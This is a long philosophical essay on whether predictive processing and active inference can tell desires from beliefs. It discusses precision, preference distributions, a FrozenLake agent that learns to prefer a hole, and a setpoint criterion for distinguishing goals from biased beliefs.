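Suppose someone acts on the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water", and then learns that the water is contaminated. They should stop drinking it, so the prediction has to be revisable. But if ordinary evidence can revise it, a long walk through a desert without water would weaken it too. Someone who has drunk on 99 of 100 thirsty occasions might start with a probability of 0.99. Ten thirsty occasions without water would lower it to 0.90, and a hundred would lower it to about 0.50, even as the walker's need for water grew. If the prediction is firm enough to survive the walk,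 the news about contamination can't change it either.

One response is to add exceptions to the prediction, such as "unless the water is contaminated, or I am fasting, or I am on hunger strike". Junker and colleagues object that the list would be practically endless. Sun and Firestone add that nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and that with enough exceptions the prediction only describes what the person has already done. On the Humean view, the person comes to prefer bottled drinks and need not change their other beliefs.

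But a hierarchy of predictions seems able to handle the contaminated water. If the firm prediction is "I stay healthy and hydrated", then the agent expects to drink from the tap only because that follows from the firm prediction. Learning that the water causes illness changes the expectation about the tap but not the firm prediction. A Humean would give much the same explanation, that the person wanted to be well all along. Hunger strikes are harder for the theory to explain, because the striker overrides a bodily need.

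*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes two experiments with rats that show different ways values can change. In one, rats had learned that a stick appeared together with a spray of extremely salty water. After an injection that mimicked salt deprivation, they went straight to the stick and gnawed it, although there was no spray. The stick had become attractive without the rats learning anything new about it. A fixed expectation about the body's salt level can explain this, because the injection creates a mismatch with that expectation. In the other experiment, rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they behaved as if it was especially satisfying in that state. They may have learned a new value, or only that sugar water relieves thirst.

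Klein's dilemma builds on a remark by the philosopher David Lewis: "Any values can go with any credences." A credence is a degree of belief. A farmer and a bride can both believe there is an 80% chance of rain while the farmer hopes for it and the bride dreads it. A single probability of rain can't represent both their shared forecast and their opposite wishes. A network of predictions could represent the difference elsewhere, for example in the farmer's expectation of a good harvest. But that expectation would have to stay high when the forecast turned dry, or the farmer would stop wanting rain as soon as it became unlikely.

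### Evidence from reward and movement

In reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, unlike in active inference, an agent estimates how likely each outcome is separately from how good it would be. Junker and colleagues cite Matteo Colombo's 2017 argument that the success of these theories supports the Humean view.

The support is limited because models that write preferences as probabilities can fit much of the same behaviour, as the choice experiments described earlier showed. But those models also store preferences separately from forecasts. The success of reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence against using a single set of predictions for both than against writing goals as probabilities.

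Yon and colleagues call precision zero-sum, because giving a prediction more weight leaves less for the evidence against it. A prediction firm enough to work as a desire therefore can't also be a belief that responds well to evidence. Yet people who watch their hand while reaching for an object can correct the movement when something unexpectedly disturbs it, so they seem to represent both where the hand is and where they want it to be.

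The brain may discount bodily signals on one pathway while responding to them on another. This proposal helps explain how the reflex works, but not how one state could represent the hand as both at the person's side and on the mug. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires. They object only to a theory on which no level distinguishes them.

Critics also point to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. People can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, or feel a strong urge to perform an action they believe has no effect. A defender could say that the person has one prediction about how the drug will feel and a firmer one that they will take it. This fits the cases, but the defender must then give up the simple idea that people act because they expect a good outcome.

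### Choosing between options

People often have to rank several options, and Junker and colleagues think this is much harder without values. Suppose someone could be offered any two or more of ten drinks, which makes 1,013 possible selections. With only conditional predictions, they might need one for each selection ("if there is tea, juice and milk, I will take the tea"). Ten values, one for each drink, would settle every case except ties. Ten levels of precision would also do this if each drink had its own prediction and the person acted on the most precise one among the drinks offered.

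Ties raise the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves halfway between two identical bales of hay. A donkey that acts on predictions can get stuck there because that is where it most expects to be. Suppose the bales are one metre to its left and right, and its prior for its own position is an equal mixture of two bell curves, one centred on each bale. If each curve has a standard deviation of half a metre, the prior has two peaks, and a slight nudge sends the donkey towards one of them. If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, the curves merge into a single peak at the midpoint, and the donkey's actions keep it there.

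A better model would have the donkey predict a full stomach and work out from that where to go. A tie would remain, but it is no worse for this donkey than for a Humean one with two equal desires, and either could break it at random. Exact ties are therefore a weak objection to the theory.

Indifference is more of a problem. Suppose a commuter doesn't care which of two equally quick routes she takes, but from habit takes the left one on nine days out of ten. She accurately predicts a 0.9 chance of going left, yet a free coffee on the other route would change her mind. Another commuter goes left just as often, but he does it because he loves the view, and he wouldn't give that up for a coffee. The theory could distinguish them by making her prediction less precise than his. But her prediction is just as reliable as his, so its lower precision would have to represent how little she cares about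 the route.

### Desires ranked by precision

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), Clark argues that the worries about motivation are misplaced. He treats desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which are positioned to cause action. As Junker and colleagues describe his view, desires are predictions that vary in form and timescale, and their relative precision determines how strongly they motivate. They are also counterfactual, because they concern what the agent would observe if it acted in a certain way.

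Someone who wants to run a marathon next spring would have a long-term prediction about the race, which supports a prediction about training this evening, and that supports predictions about how their legs will move. If they also predict an evening on the sofa, the more precise prediction determines what they do. This gives a single account of long-term plans, conflicting desires and giving in to temptation. Dewhurst, in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, notes that Clark compares such predictions to Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe a situation and direct action. Dewhurst adds that the account may reverse the usual order of explanation, making the feeling of wanting something a consequence of the predictions that cause action.

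What sets the precision is less clear. Van de Cruys and colleagues list several sources. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, repetition makes habits precise, and people learn other expectations from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily become more precise than bodily ones. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) likewise starts from the idea that the brain prioritizes certain predictions.

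These sources may explain how someone came to have a goal. But Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that whether an expectation acts as a goal or a belief depends on how confident the agent is of attaining it. They give the example of a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, finds that she isn't, and revises the expectation. People do sometimes give up goals this way, but they can also keep badly wanting what they have little hope of getting, and be sure they could do many things they don't want to do. Confidence of success and strength of desire can vary independently, so one measure of precision can't represent both.

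Sun and Firestone's cases of pessimism raise the same difficulty. Someone going out predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to watch them. If confident predictions brought about the actions they describe, this one should make the person drink more. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precise predictions about the body's movements have a special connection to action, and that this explains why predicting a stock-market crash doesn't make anyone cause one.

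Drinking, however, does consist of bodily movements, and years of similar evenings may support the prediction that the person will drink. Something has to stop this prediction from turning into predictions about lifting the glass, but it isn't clear what would if precision represents how well the evidence supports a prediction. Precision could do this if it instead represented how much the person wants the predicted outcome, but it would then function as a desire.

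## Is a preference distribution a desire under another name?

The later version of active inference has a preference distribution, C, so it doesn't need precision to stand in for desire. It stores C separately from the agent's knowledge of observations (A) and transitions (B). C looks a lot like a desire, but several of the theory's developers call it a belief.

### What the authors write and what the equations do

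Friston, Rigoli and colleagues introduced expected free energy in 2015 and defined preferred outcomes as "outcomes one expects, a priori, to be realized through behavior". In their textbook *Active Inference* (2022), Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that an agent's preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it will do and encounter. They admit that replacing value with belief looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the incentive value of an outcome with its prior log probability and concludes that the theory needs no separate representation of value.

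But Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, write that the theory "explicitly preserves" the division between beliefs and desires, and they place C with desires. Friston is a co-author, so his name is on both descriptions.

The equations favour reading C, the preference distribution, as a desire rather than a belief about what the thermostat will encounter. Suppose the thermostat's furnace and heater both break, so that every plan leaves a 50% chance of a warm room, while C still assigns warmth a probability of 0.9. The thermostat uses only the 0.5 to predict its sensor's next report. It uses the 0.9 only to score its plans, which now all have the same risk, 0.51. If C were a belief about what the thermostat will encounter, the thermostat would hold two contradictory beliefs about the next hour.

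Preferences affect what an agent believes it will do, as Parr and colleagues say, but the agent calculates that belief from both its preference distribution, C, and its forecasts, so the belief is not the same thing as C. Similarly, someone who likes coffee may expect to drink some tomorrow. If they learn that the shops will be shut, they will stop expecting to drink it but will still like coffee.

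### Two marks of a desire

Junker and colleagues call the later version "preference" predictive processing, to contrast it with the "optimistic" version that relies on stubborn predictions. They think that both critics and defenders have wrongly treated the two as one theory with no room for desires. On their reading, preferred outcomes have two features that mark them as desires:

- The agent uses them as the benchmark for choosing plans, much as a chess player picks a move because its likely consequences are close to the ones the player wants.
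- They are independent of the agent's beliefs about how its environment works, and if they change at all, they change by separate rules.

Their example is an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. It starts out not knowing what colour each part of its environment is, explores, and finds only blue. It correctly learns to expect blue everywhere, but it still prefers red.

The agent might start with equal odds for red and blue, as if it had already seen each colour once. After 20 blue observations, it gives red a probability of 1/22, or about 0.05, while its preference distribution, C, still gives red 0.9. An agent with a single set of expectations would have to give up either the goal or the accurate forecast.

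The second mark, surviving contrary evidence, wouldn't be enough by itself to make something a desire. A programmer could freeze any belief, such as the agent's estimate of its starting square, so that evidence no longer changed it. That belief would still lack the first mark, because the agent would use it to work out where its plans lead, not to rate the results.

The second mark also fails in some versions of the theory. If the agent derives its preferred observations from A, they change as it learns about its sensor. But the agent's preferences about states stay the same, so it still has something that works as a desire.

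### Movements and decisions

*Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) addresses the worry that active inference conflicts with the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and intentions, because its mathematics has no term for desire. Smith and colleagues argue that models of decision-making do contain desires, under other names, while models of motor control, in which a predicted sensation drives a reflex, need none.

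According to the summary of this proposal in *Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025), the agent's preferred states are what it desires, and precision can represent how strongly it desires them. Precision means the agent's confidence that an action will lead to the preferred state. This raises the earlier problem that an agent can want something without expecting to get it. C can represent the strength of a desire without relying on that confidence. For example, a preference of 0.999 for warmth is stronger than one of 0.9, however likely the furnace is to work.

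Junker and colleagues have a similar difficulty with their example of a dieter. They say the dieter can recognise that cake would satisfy some of their preferences and still choose the healthier option, because the plan of following the diet has become highly precise. In the standard scheme, however, precision multiplies the scores of all plans equally, so it can't change which plan is best. A precision that favoured only the diet would amount to another preference. It would be simpler to give the dieter a preference about their health next year that competes with the preference for cake.

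The exemption for motor control is also questionable. As Bradshaw and colleagues point out, people correct their movements while making them, so even a model of reaching may need one representation for where the hand is and another for where it should go. The second needn't be a desire in the everyday sense, since someone reaching for a mug of tea wants the tea but probably has no attitude towards the angle of their elbow.

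Intentions are harder to map onto active inference. Friston and several co-authors suggest that an agent behaving intentionally aims at preferred hidden states, and they treat these preferences as prior beliefs that the agent will bring those states about. Junker and colleagues doubt that such beliefs could do everything philosophers expect of intentions, such as settling a choice and structuring later plans. Another option is to identify an intention with the plan the agent has selected. This would make intentions a product of beliefs and desires, a view that some philosophers accept and others reject.

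Smith and colleagues mainly want to show that the theory is consistent with everyday psychology. Junker and colleagues also ask how an agent could acquire its preferences, because they think an agent benefits from having desires only if it can change them independently of its beliefs.

### Learning to like a hole

In most simulations, the programmer writes the preference distribution, C, by hand. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, let an agent learn it. They used a 3-by-3 grid version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee. The Frisbee was in one of two squares and a hole was in the other, but the agent didn't know which. It could see its position and whether its score was positive, negative or neutral.

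The hand-written preference distribution, C, made a positive score about 3,000 times as probable as a negative one. With it, the agent averaged 99.88 points out of 100 when the Frisbee stayed in the same place. With no preferences, the agent averaged 50.03, because it ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee. Finding either one reveals where the other is, so curiosity alone gave the agent no reason to favor the Frisbee.

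The researchers then removed the preferences and introduced learning in stages. An agent that could learn only A explored efficiently, without revisiting squares. Next, they held A fixed and let the agent learn C from what it observed, using Dirichlet counts, which are running tallies of how often each outcome has occurred. Each tally started at 1, and the agent's preference for an outcome was that outcome's tally divided by the sum of all the tallies.

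In some runs the agent came across the hole first. It couldn't climb out, so it kept observing itself in the hole and came to prefer being there. In other runs it kept getting the Frisbee and came to prefer that. When the agent could learn both A and C, it explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

The agent kept a separate tally for each time step. Suppose it is in the hole at step 4 in five consecutive episodes, and each observation adds one to the tally. The counts for that step are then 1 for a positive score, 6 for a negative score and 1 for a neutral score, so the agent now prefers a negative score with a probability of 0.75, against 0.125 for a positive one. Even a single fall would have made the hole twice as attractive as the Frisbee. The preference makes another visit more likely, and each visit strengthens it.

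Sajid and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction. They point out that reward functions are hard to specify, and they think what counts as rewarding depends on the agent, not its environment. By their standard, an agent succeeds if it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it, so an agent that concludes it is a creature that "enjoys spending time in holes" has succeeded.

This defence is reasonable within the simulation, where nothing hurts the agent and the square is a "hole" only because the designers called it one. It is much less convincing for animals. An animal that fell into a real pit and came to like it would starve, even if it behaved consistently. Creatures with bodies therefore need some preferences before experience starts to shape the others.

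A follow-up paper, *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), describes a more elaborate agent called Pepper, which learns preferences over states or outcomes. In a volatile environment, Pepper stays uncertain about what it prefers and so keeps exploring. An early accident is therefore less likely to fix its preferences permanently, but they still come from its own history.

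### Two stores filled from the same evidence

Junker and colleagues object with a story about an agent that moves to an Italian village with one restaurant. It tries everything on the menu, then orders at random and keeps a tally. It notices that it has chosen spaghetti slightly more often than anything else and begins to favour it. Eventually it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti and eats nothing else for the rest of its life. People don't usually learn what they like this way. They can decide that a dish is bad after one bite, and they can get tired of one they have eaten every night.

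The story also shows why a separate store for preferences isn't enough. If C learns from the same observations as the agent's beliefs, by the same kind of counting, the two will come to agree. In the red-and-blue example, suppose C starts with a count of 9 for red and 1 for blue, which gives the original preference of 0.9, and then learns from what the agent sees:

| Blue observations | Forecast of red | Preference for red, if fixed | Preference for red, if learned by counting |
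|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

By the ninth blue observation, the agent prefers blue. It still has two tables and judges its plans against one of them, so its preference keeps the first mark of a desire but has lost the second.

Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't like one thing and expect another. That is slightly too strong for the FrozenLake agent, which has two separate tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state, while table C records how often the agent has had each kind of outcome, regardless of state. The agent can therefore know exactly where the Frisbee is and still prefer the hole. But it can't go on preferring an outcome that it hardly ever gets. Such a preference is closer to a habit than to a desire, and it would be useless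 to an animal in a famine, which has to keep seeking food that it rarely finds.

Junker and colleagues think the remedy is probably a non-Bayesian learning rule for values. But an agent could also keep a fixed preference for a few bodily outcomes, such as pleasant tastes and the absence of pain, and use ordinary Bayesian learning to find out which foods produce them. If a bite distinguishes good dishes from bad ones 95% of the time, a single pleasant bite raises the probability that a dish is good from 0.5 to 0.95. The agent would start ordering the dish because its beliefs about it had changed, while C stayed the same. If its model also included how recently it had eaten the dish, it could learn to expect less pleasure from the tenth plate of spaghetti.

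This would keep all the learning Bayesian, but it wouldn't get rid of desires, because the preference for pleasant tastes would still be a benchmark that the agent's experience doesn't revise. It also wouldn't explain how anyone acquires a new basic value, if people ever do.

### Parsimony or scope

Junker and colleagues turn this into a dilemma for predictive processing as a whole. The theory's main attractions are that it is parsimonious, using only predictions and Bayesian updating, and that it is supposed to explain everything the mind does. If its defenders treat preferences as ordinary prior beliefs, updated on the same evidence as the rest, the theory stays parsimonious but can't explain how people change their values and their beliefs independently. If they let preferences follow their own rules, the theory can explain this, but it then includes desires, much as reinforcement learning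 does.

The same choice affects how the theory explains action. In the optimistic version, what the agent does depends on which predictions are precise at a given moment. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent itself adjusts precision to suit its purposes, the explanation assumes a second agent inside the first, whose motives also need explaining. The preference version avoids this problem because the comparison with C determines which plan scores best.

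Giving up parsimony seems to be the smaller loss, because the working models already store the preference distribution, C, separately, and their success at planning depends on it. Defenders can avoid the word "desire" by calling C a belief, but the agent still needs two kinds of state with different functions.

### Does the free energy principle make every goal a belief?

Some defenders would answer by appealing to the free energy principle, the more general claim behind active inference. It holds that anything that keeps itself in existence must minimise free energy, or at least appear to. A living thing stays within a limited range of states, and in this sense it "expects" to be in them. Friston concludes that goals, rewards and desires don't exist as such, and that there are only systems that appear to model and predict their surroundings. Philosophers call this picture of the mind the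 "desert landscape". If this picture is right, the preference distribution C must be a belief, whatever role it has in the equations.

Junker and colleagues answer that whether the desert landscape follows depends on how one reads the free energy principle. It might only mean that we can describe any persisting system, such as a rock, an oil drop or a person, as if it minimised free energy. The principle then places no limits on the mechanisms inside, and a person's mechanism can include desires. Or it might mean that persisting systems survive through mechanisms that actually minimise free energy. The desert landscape then follows only if we also assume that no such mechanism can contain desires, and agents with a separate C seem to be counterexamples to that assumption.

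They add that using a model of planning doesn't commit anyone to the principle, because a modeler can score plans by expected free energy without making a claim about everything that exists.

The red-and-blue agent also shows that "expect" means different things in the principle and in the planning equations. The agent sees blue its whole life, so an observer who inferred its "expectations" from the states it usually occupies would say that it expects blue, even though its C gives red a probability of 0.9. The two distributions will be closer for preferences that an organism must satisfy to survive, because an animal that was always far from its preferred temperature would soon die. But people also want things they can live without, and the states they usually occupy may reveal little about those wants.

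### Feelings, first priors and deferred action

Two more recent accounts try to explain desire without treating it as a separate kind of state. Kiverstein and colleagues call the predictions that the brain prioritises "first priors". They argue that agents use these in "affective sense-making", which roughly means that an agent senses through feelings how a situation matters to it. Feelings then help to set the precision of other predictions, and the agent experiences its surroundings as a "field of inviting affordances", or opportunities for action. On this view, a tap would stand out to a thirsty person, but someone who has just had a drink would hardly notice it.

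This helps with the previous section's question about what makes one prediction more precise than another, but it is less clear that it removes the need for desires. A situation can matter to an agent only in relation to something the agent needs, and the first priors have to supply that. If those priors stay the same while the agent learns that its needs aren't being met, they have both marks that Junker and colleagues describe.

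Krupnik argues more directly that the dichotomy between belief and desire is unnecessary. Because the brain has no direct access to the outside world, Krupnik writes, it can desire only its own internal goal states, which it predicts. But even if the brain can desire only internal states, it doesn't follow that its desires are predictions. Its beliefs are internal too, and this doesn't make them desires. The thermostat stores its forecast of 0.5 and its preference of 0.9 in the same memory but uses them differently.

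Part of this disagreement is about what "desire" means. Junker and colleagues count any attitude in favour of something as a desire, while Krupnik reserves the term for conscious, emotional decision-making and allows that habits work without desire. Krupnik is mainly interested in deferred action, the ability to hold back while deciding whether to act. Bacteria don't seem to have this ability, because signals from their receptors go directly to the molecular motor that moves them. Honeybees do, since they can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to find the food.

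Krupnik connects deferral with the difference between reflexive active inference, in which an agent acts on a prediction immediately, and planning, in which it considers future consequences. Smith and colleagues similarly distinguish movements from decisions. An agent that plans still chooses by comparing its forecasts with its prior preferences.

Krupnik also concludes that people with disorders such as depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder subjectively desire their disorders, even though they suffer. This is hard to reconcile with people seeking treatment for a compulsion, who may confidently predict that they will wash their hands again tonight while wanting that prediction to be wrong.

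## Can a setpoint criterion tell a goal from a biased belief?

In the models described so far, the tables have labels, so anyone who reads the equations can see which one the agent uses to rate its plans. The setpoint criterion is a proposal for telling goals from biased beliefs in an unfamiliar system, where there are no labels.

The criterion requires a stored value, a comparison between that value and something the system senses, and an output that shrinks the difference. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) describes a controller in nearly the same terms, as a system that maintains a "latent control objective" and acts to regulate its sensory input. The paper treats animals' objectives as a useful modelling assumption, because biologists disagree about what role they play in living things.

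### Which side gives way

Suppose two identical rooms are at 17 degrees. One has a thermostat set to 20, and every ten minutes its heater halves the gap between the room's temperature and that setting. The other has a wall display that shows a smoothed estimate of the temperature. The estimate starts at 20 and moves halfway towards the latest reading every ten minutes.

In both rooms the gap goes from 3 degrees to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Both devices have a stored value, a comparison and an output that shrinks the difference. After an hour, the first room is at almost 20 degrees, while the second room is still at 17 and its display now shows about 17.

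The word "acts" needs a definition before it can exclude the display, because revising an estimate and preparing an action are both computations inside a trained network. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) points to one, because in its account action lowers free energy only by changing sensory signals.

The criterion therefore needs an extra clause. A stored value is a goal if, when it differs from whatever the system compares it with, the system changes the thing it is compared with and leaves the stored value alone. Direction of fit then depends on which of the two the system changes.

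The thermostat meets the setpoint criterion because its dial stays at 20 however cold the room gets. The dial also doesn't bias any belief about the room, since the thermostat registers only the reading of 17.

But passing the setpoint criterion shows less than the word "goal" may suggest. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that a state that shapes behaviour represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A spinal neuron that makes a muscle contract does only one thing, so Ward calls it a "trigger". A dial that can only switch one furnace on and off looks more like the neuron. The case that the dial represents a warm room would be stronger if the thermostat could also close the windows.

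### When the stored value can move

Now replace the dial with an expectation that evidence can revise. It starts at 20, the room starts at 17, and the room loses no heat. Each minute the heater closes 10% of the gap. At the same time, the expectation moves towards the reading by a fraction Po / (Po + Pp) of the gap, where Po is the precision of the sensor and Pp that of the expectation. If Po is 1 and both precisions stay fixed, the two sides meet at these temperatures:

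| Precision of the expectation | Fraction revised each minute | Where the two sides meet | Share of the gap closed by heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 19.7 | 91% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 18.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 17.5 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 17.3 | 11% |

The expectation in the top row behaves mostly like a goal, and the one in the bottom row behaves mostly like a belief. There is no precision at which one turns into the other.

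The result also depends on the heater. If it closed half the gap each minute, heating would close 83% of the gap for an expectation with a precision of 9, up from 50%. A more powerful heater would therefore make the same stored expectation look more like a goal. The share closed by heating describes the whole system, so a low share may only mean that the system is weak.

Under the amended criterion, whether an agent's single stubborn prior counts as a goal or a biased belief is a matter of degree. The same variable drives the heating and biases the estimate, as it did for the cold body, and I see no further fact that would settle which of the two the variable really is.

 

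### Preferences compared with forecasts

An agent with a separate preference distribution can act when there is no gap between what it wants and what it senses. Suppose its room is warm and its sensor reads "fine". The agent forecasts a 50% chance that the room will still be warm in an hour if the furnace is off, and an 80% chance if it is on. Its preference distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.9, so the agent turns the furnace on. An observer who compared the preference only with the present reading would find nothing to correct.

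A planning agent may even move away from its goal temporarily. When the mountain car is backing up, its position alone would suggest that its goal is on the wrong slope.

Some descriptions of active inference suggest a comparison that fits the stubborn-prediction version but not an agent that plans. For example, *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes perception, action and learning as reducing the discrepancies between the data an agent observes and its "prior predictions or expectations", which include its preferences.

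Once the observer looks at forecasts, the agent has three ways to close a gap:

- It can choose a different plan, which has a different forecast.
- It can change the preference, like the FrozenLake agent that came to prefer the hole.
- It can forecast a better result from the same plan, like the driver who became almost sure that the bridge was open.

We expect a goal to change which plan the agent chooses. If the agent instead forecasts a better result from the same plan, that is an optimistic belief. To tell the two apart, the observer has to hold the plan fixed and check whether the forecast changes with the preference. If the preference for warmth changes and the forecast for the furnace stays at 80%, the preference is working as a goal without biasing that forecast. If the forecast changes too, the preference is distorting it.

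So the criterion works for this agent, provided the observer applies it to the forecast for each plan and measures the gap as the agent does. An observer who assumed the setpoint was simply "warm" would think the thermostat that rejected a guaranteed warm room had made a mistake.

### A confident walk to the wrong street

The fourth system is a walker who wants bread and whose map puts the bakery on Mill Street, when it is on Station Road. The walker heads for Mill Street, goes around some roadworks and gets back on course.

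While the walker is on the way, "Mill Street" meets every part of the amended criterion. The walker stores it as a destination, compares it with their present position, and changes that position. It also passes Ward's test, since the walker can get there by several routes. The criterion is right to count reaching Mill Street as one of the walker's goals for now. But the walker has this goal only because of a false belief about the bakery, which the criterion doesn't detect.

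The difference appears when the walker arrives. Suppose they were 95% sure the map was right, and would overlook a bakery 2% of the time when one was there. After they look at the street once and see no bakery, their confidence that it is there falls to about 28%. They revise their belief rather than try to build a bakery on Mill Street to make the map correct. They also give up the destination, but they still want bread.

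*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that this flexibility is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In its example, someone who wants to avoid injury learns that regular stretching helps and adds it to their routine. The goal combines with new knowledge to produce new behaviour. Likewise, a walker who wants bread will go to Station Road once they have a correct map.

A very firm belief is harder to tell from a goal, because it resists evidence much as a goal does. If the walker had been 99.99% sure of the map, one look at the street would have left them 99.5% sure, and they would have gone on searching. But they would still have done nothing to make the belief true.

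For the wrong-map agent, the result depends on which state the observer tests. The criterion correctly classifies the belief about the bakery as a belief and the desire for bread as a goal. If the observer tests only the destination, the criterion classifies it as a goal but doesn't show whether the agent wants to be there for its own sake.

### Descriptions that fit anything

All four systems have something inside them to examine. But the free energy principle describes persisting systems in general as if they held prior predictions about the states they occupy. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) similarly presents active inference as a description of behaviour that meets some broad physical assumptions.

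A marble jitters at the bottom of a bowl, and its position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If someone pushes it 3 centimetres from the bottom, the surprise of its position rises by 4.5 nats. The marble then rolls back, and the surprise falls. An observer can say that the marble "predicts" it will be at the bottom of the bowl and acts to make the prediction true.

The marble fails the first part of the criterion because neither it nor the bowl stores a target position and compares it with the marble's current position. The description fits the marble anyway, and if a description fits a system whether or not the system stores a goal, the fit is not evidence that it stores one.

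The Watt governor is a harder case. As the steam engine speeds up, the governor's spinning balls swing outwards and close the valve. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts the philosopher Tim van Gelder's argument that the governor does this without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with a target, but the governor has no separate step for either, because its parts push on one another.

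*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* suggests that we are warranted in saying a system has a model of its own if that claim leads to testable predictions nobody would have made without it. The same standard seems right for goals. If a thermostat stores a target of 20, changing that one value to 22 should warm the room by 2 degrees. Saying that the marble stores a target adds nothing to what we can already predict from the shape of the bowl.

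Looser definitions of a goal can be useful, but meeting one doesn't show that there is a stored value to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which calls a decision goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that it optimises some utility function. This applies to a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, whatever is in the mouse's head. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and accepts goals that nobody set, such as those that emerge from the history of a scientific field. It considers such attributions good enough for asking whether someone is in control.

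### Is the model stored anywhere?

Some proponents of active inference doubt that an organism stores its generative model at all. In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) argue that an organism's internal states encode only its current best guess about what is causing its sensations. The organism "enacts" the generative model, meaning that its behaviour keeps it in the states that the model makes probable. They reject the idea that the model is like a map in the head, which resembles the world, can be consulted offline and can be wrong.

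This would leave little in an animal for the setpoint criterion to apply to. Their diagram of the generative model includes the preference distribution C alongside A and B. If brain states encode none of these, the animal has no stored preference to compare with anything. The model couldn't be a biased belief either, because something that encodes nothing can't misrepresent the facts, so only the best guess could be wrong.

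Their argument is a persuasive warning against reading stored goals into the mathematics, but it doesn't show that animals have none. In a simulated agent, C is a list of numbers in memory that a programmer can read and edit. Ramstead and colleagues also say that the generative model has "causal bite" because it helps to select actions, and in a real organism something physical has to do this.

The way a system's parts are connected might set its goal. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal coil bends as the room cools until it switches on the heater. The position of the switch relative to the coil determines the temperature at which this happens, though no component stores that temperature as a number. A brain or a neural network might likewise hold a goal in its connections. Someone who looked only at its activity would then miss the goal, even though editing the right connections would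 change what the system pursued.

### Is it better to call it a feedback controller?

Steven Byrnes, in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), argues that describing a thermostat as predicting the room's temperature makes the thermostat harder to understand. He quizzes readers on what happens if its spring is sticky, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater, which runs either only when both call for heat or when at least one does.

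The answers are easy to work out in terms of feedback. Suppose the two thermostats are set to 20 and 18. If both must call for heat before the heating turns on, the room stays near 18. If either one is enough, it stays near 20. The first case is confusing if we describe the thermostats as making predictions, because the "prediction" of 20 is always wrong and nothing corrects it.

The quiz is also a useful test of the setpoint criterion. When both thermostats must call for heat, the one set to 20 stores a value and compares the room's temperature with it, but the system never heats the room to 20. Turning that dial down to 19 changes nothing, while turning it down to 16 cools the room. Whether a stored value controls the outcome can therefore depend on the other values in the system.

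Byrnes also separates explicit from implicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, because somebody has optimised its current signal to match a later one. A thermostat "predicts" only in the sense that it keeps the temperature steady. This distinction helps tell a goal from a biased belief because it depends on what shaped the stored value. An optimistic forecast is still a forecast if the process that produced it was supposed to match the facts but did so badly.

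Byrnes argues that changing predictions and changing the world can't be the same algorithm, because agents learn them differently. After a failed prediction, the agent can see from the observation what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it has to find out by trial and error what would have worked. This conclusion is too strong for simple reflexes. An agent that already knows that shivering warms it can calculate which way to act from the same error that corrects its estimate. The argument is stronger when the agent doesn't know what its actions do.

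Defenders of active inference reply that control theory works well for engineered devices but may be an incomplete guide to brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. They also argue that treating a lizard as a reinforcement learner is a hypothesis, which should be judged against others by how well it predicts the lizard's behavior. Finally, they argue that even if perception and action use separate algorithms, the two interact within one animal and so are worth studying together.

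These are good reasons to keep a general theory, but we still need to distinguish the stored values that evidence changes from those the animal acts to satisfy, and a theory of the whole animal can include that distinction. Some defenders also concede that the free energy principle doesn't explain where an agent's preferences come from, and that active inference has to assume them. We therefore can't conclude from the principle alone that a particular system has a goal.

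### Steering and choosing

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, avoids confusing beliefs with goals by giving them different forms. It represents beliefs as probabilities and goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But real agents build both out of the same concepts, and learning can change those concepts. Someone who discovers that a bakery's "fresh" bread arrives frozen may revise both what they expect to buy there and what they want. Active inference makes this connection easier to represent, but it also makes goals and beliefs look alike.

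Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) defends giving goals and beliefs the same form. A goal-model is like a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Beliefs and goals can then be compared by the distance between them, which a utility function doesn't provide. An architect may have a detailed ideal of a cathedral without being able to score every possible cathedral. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is.

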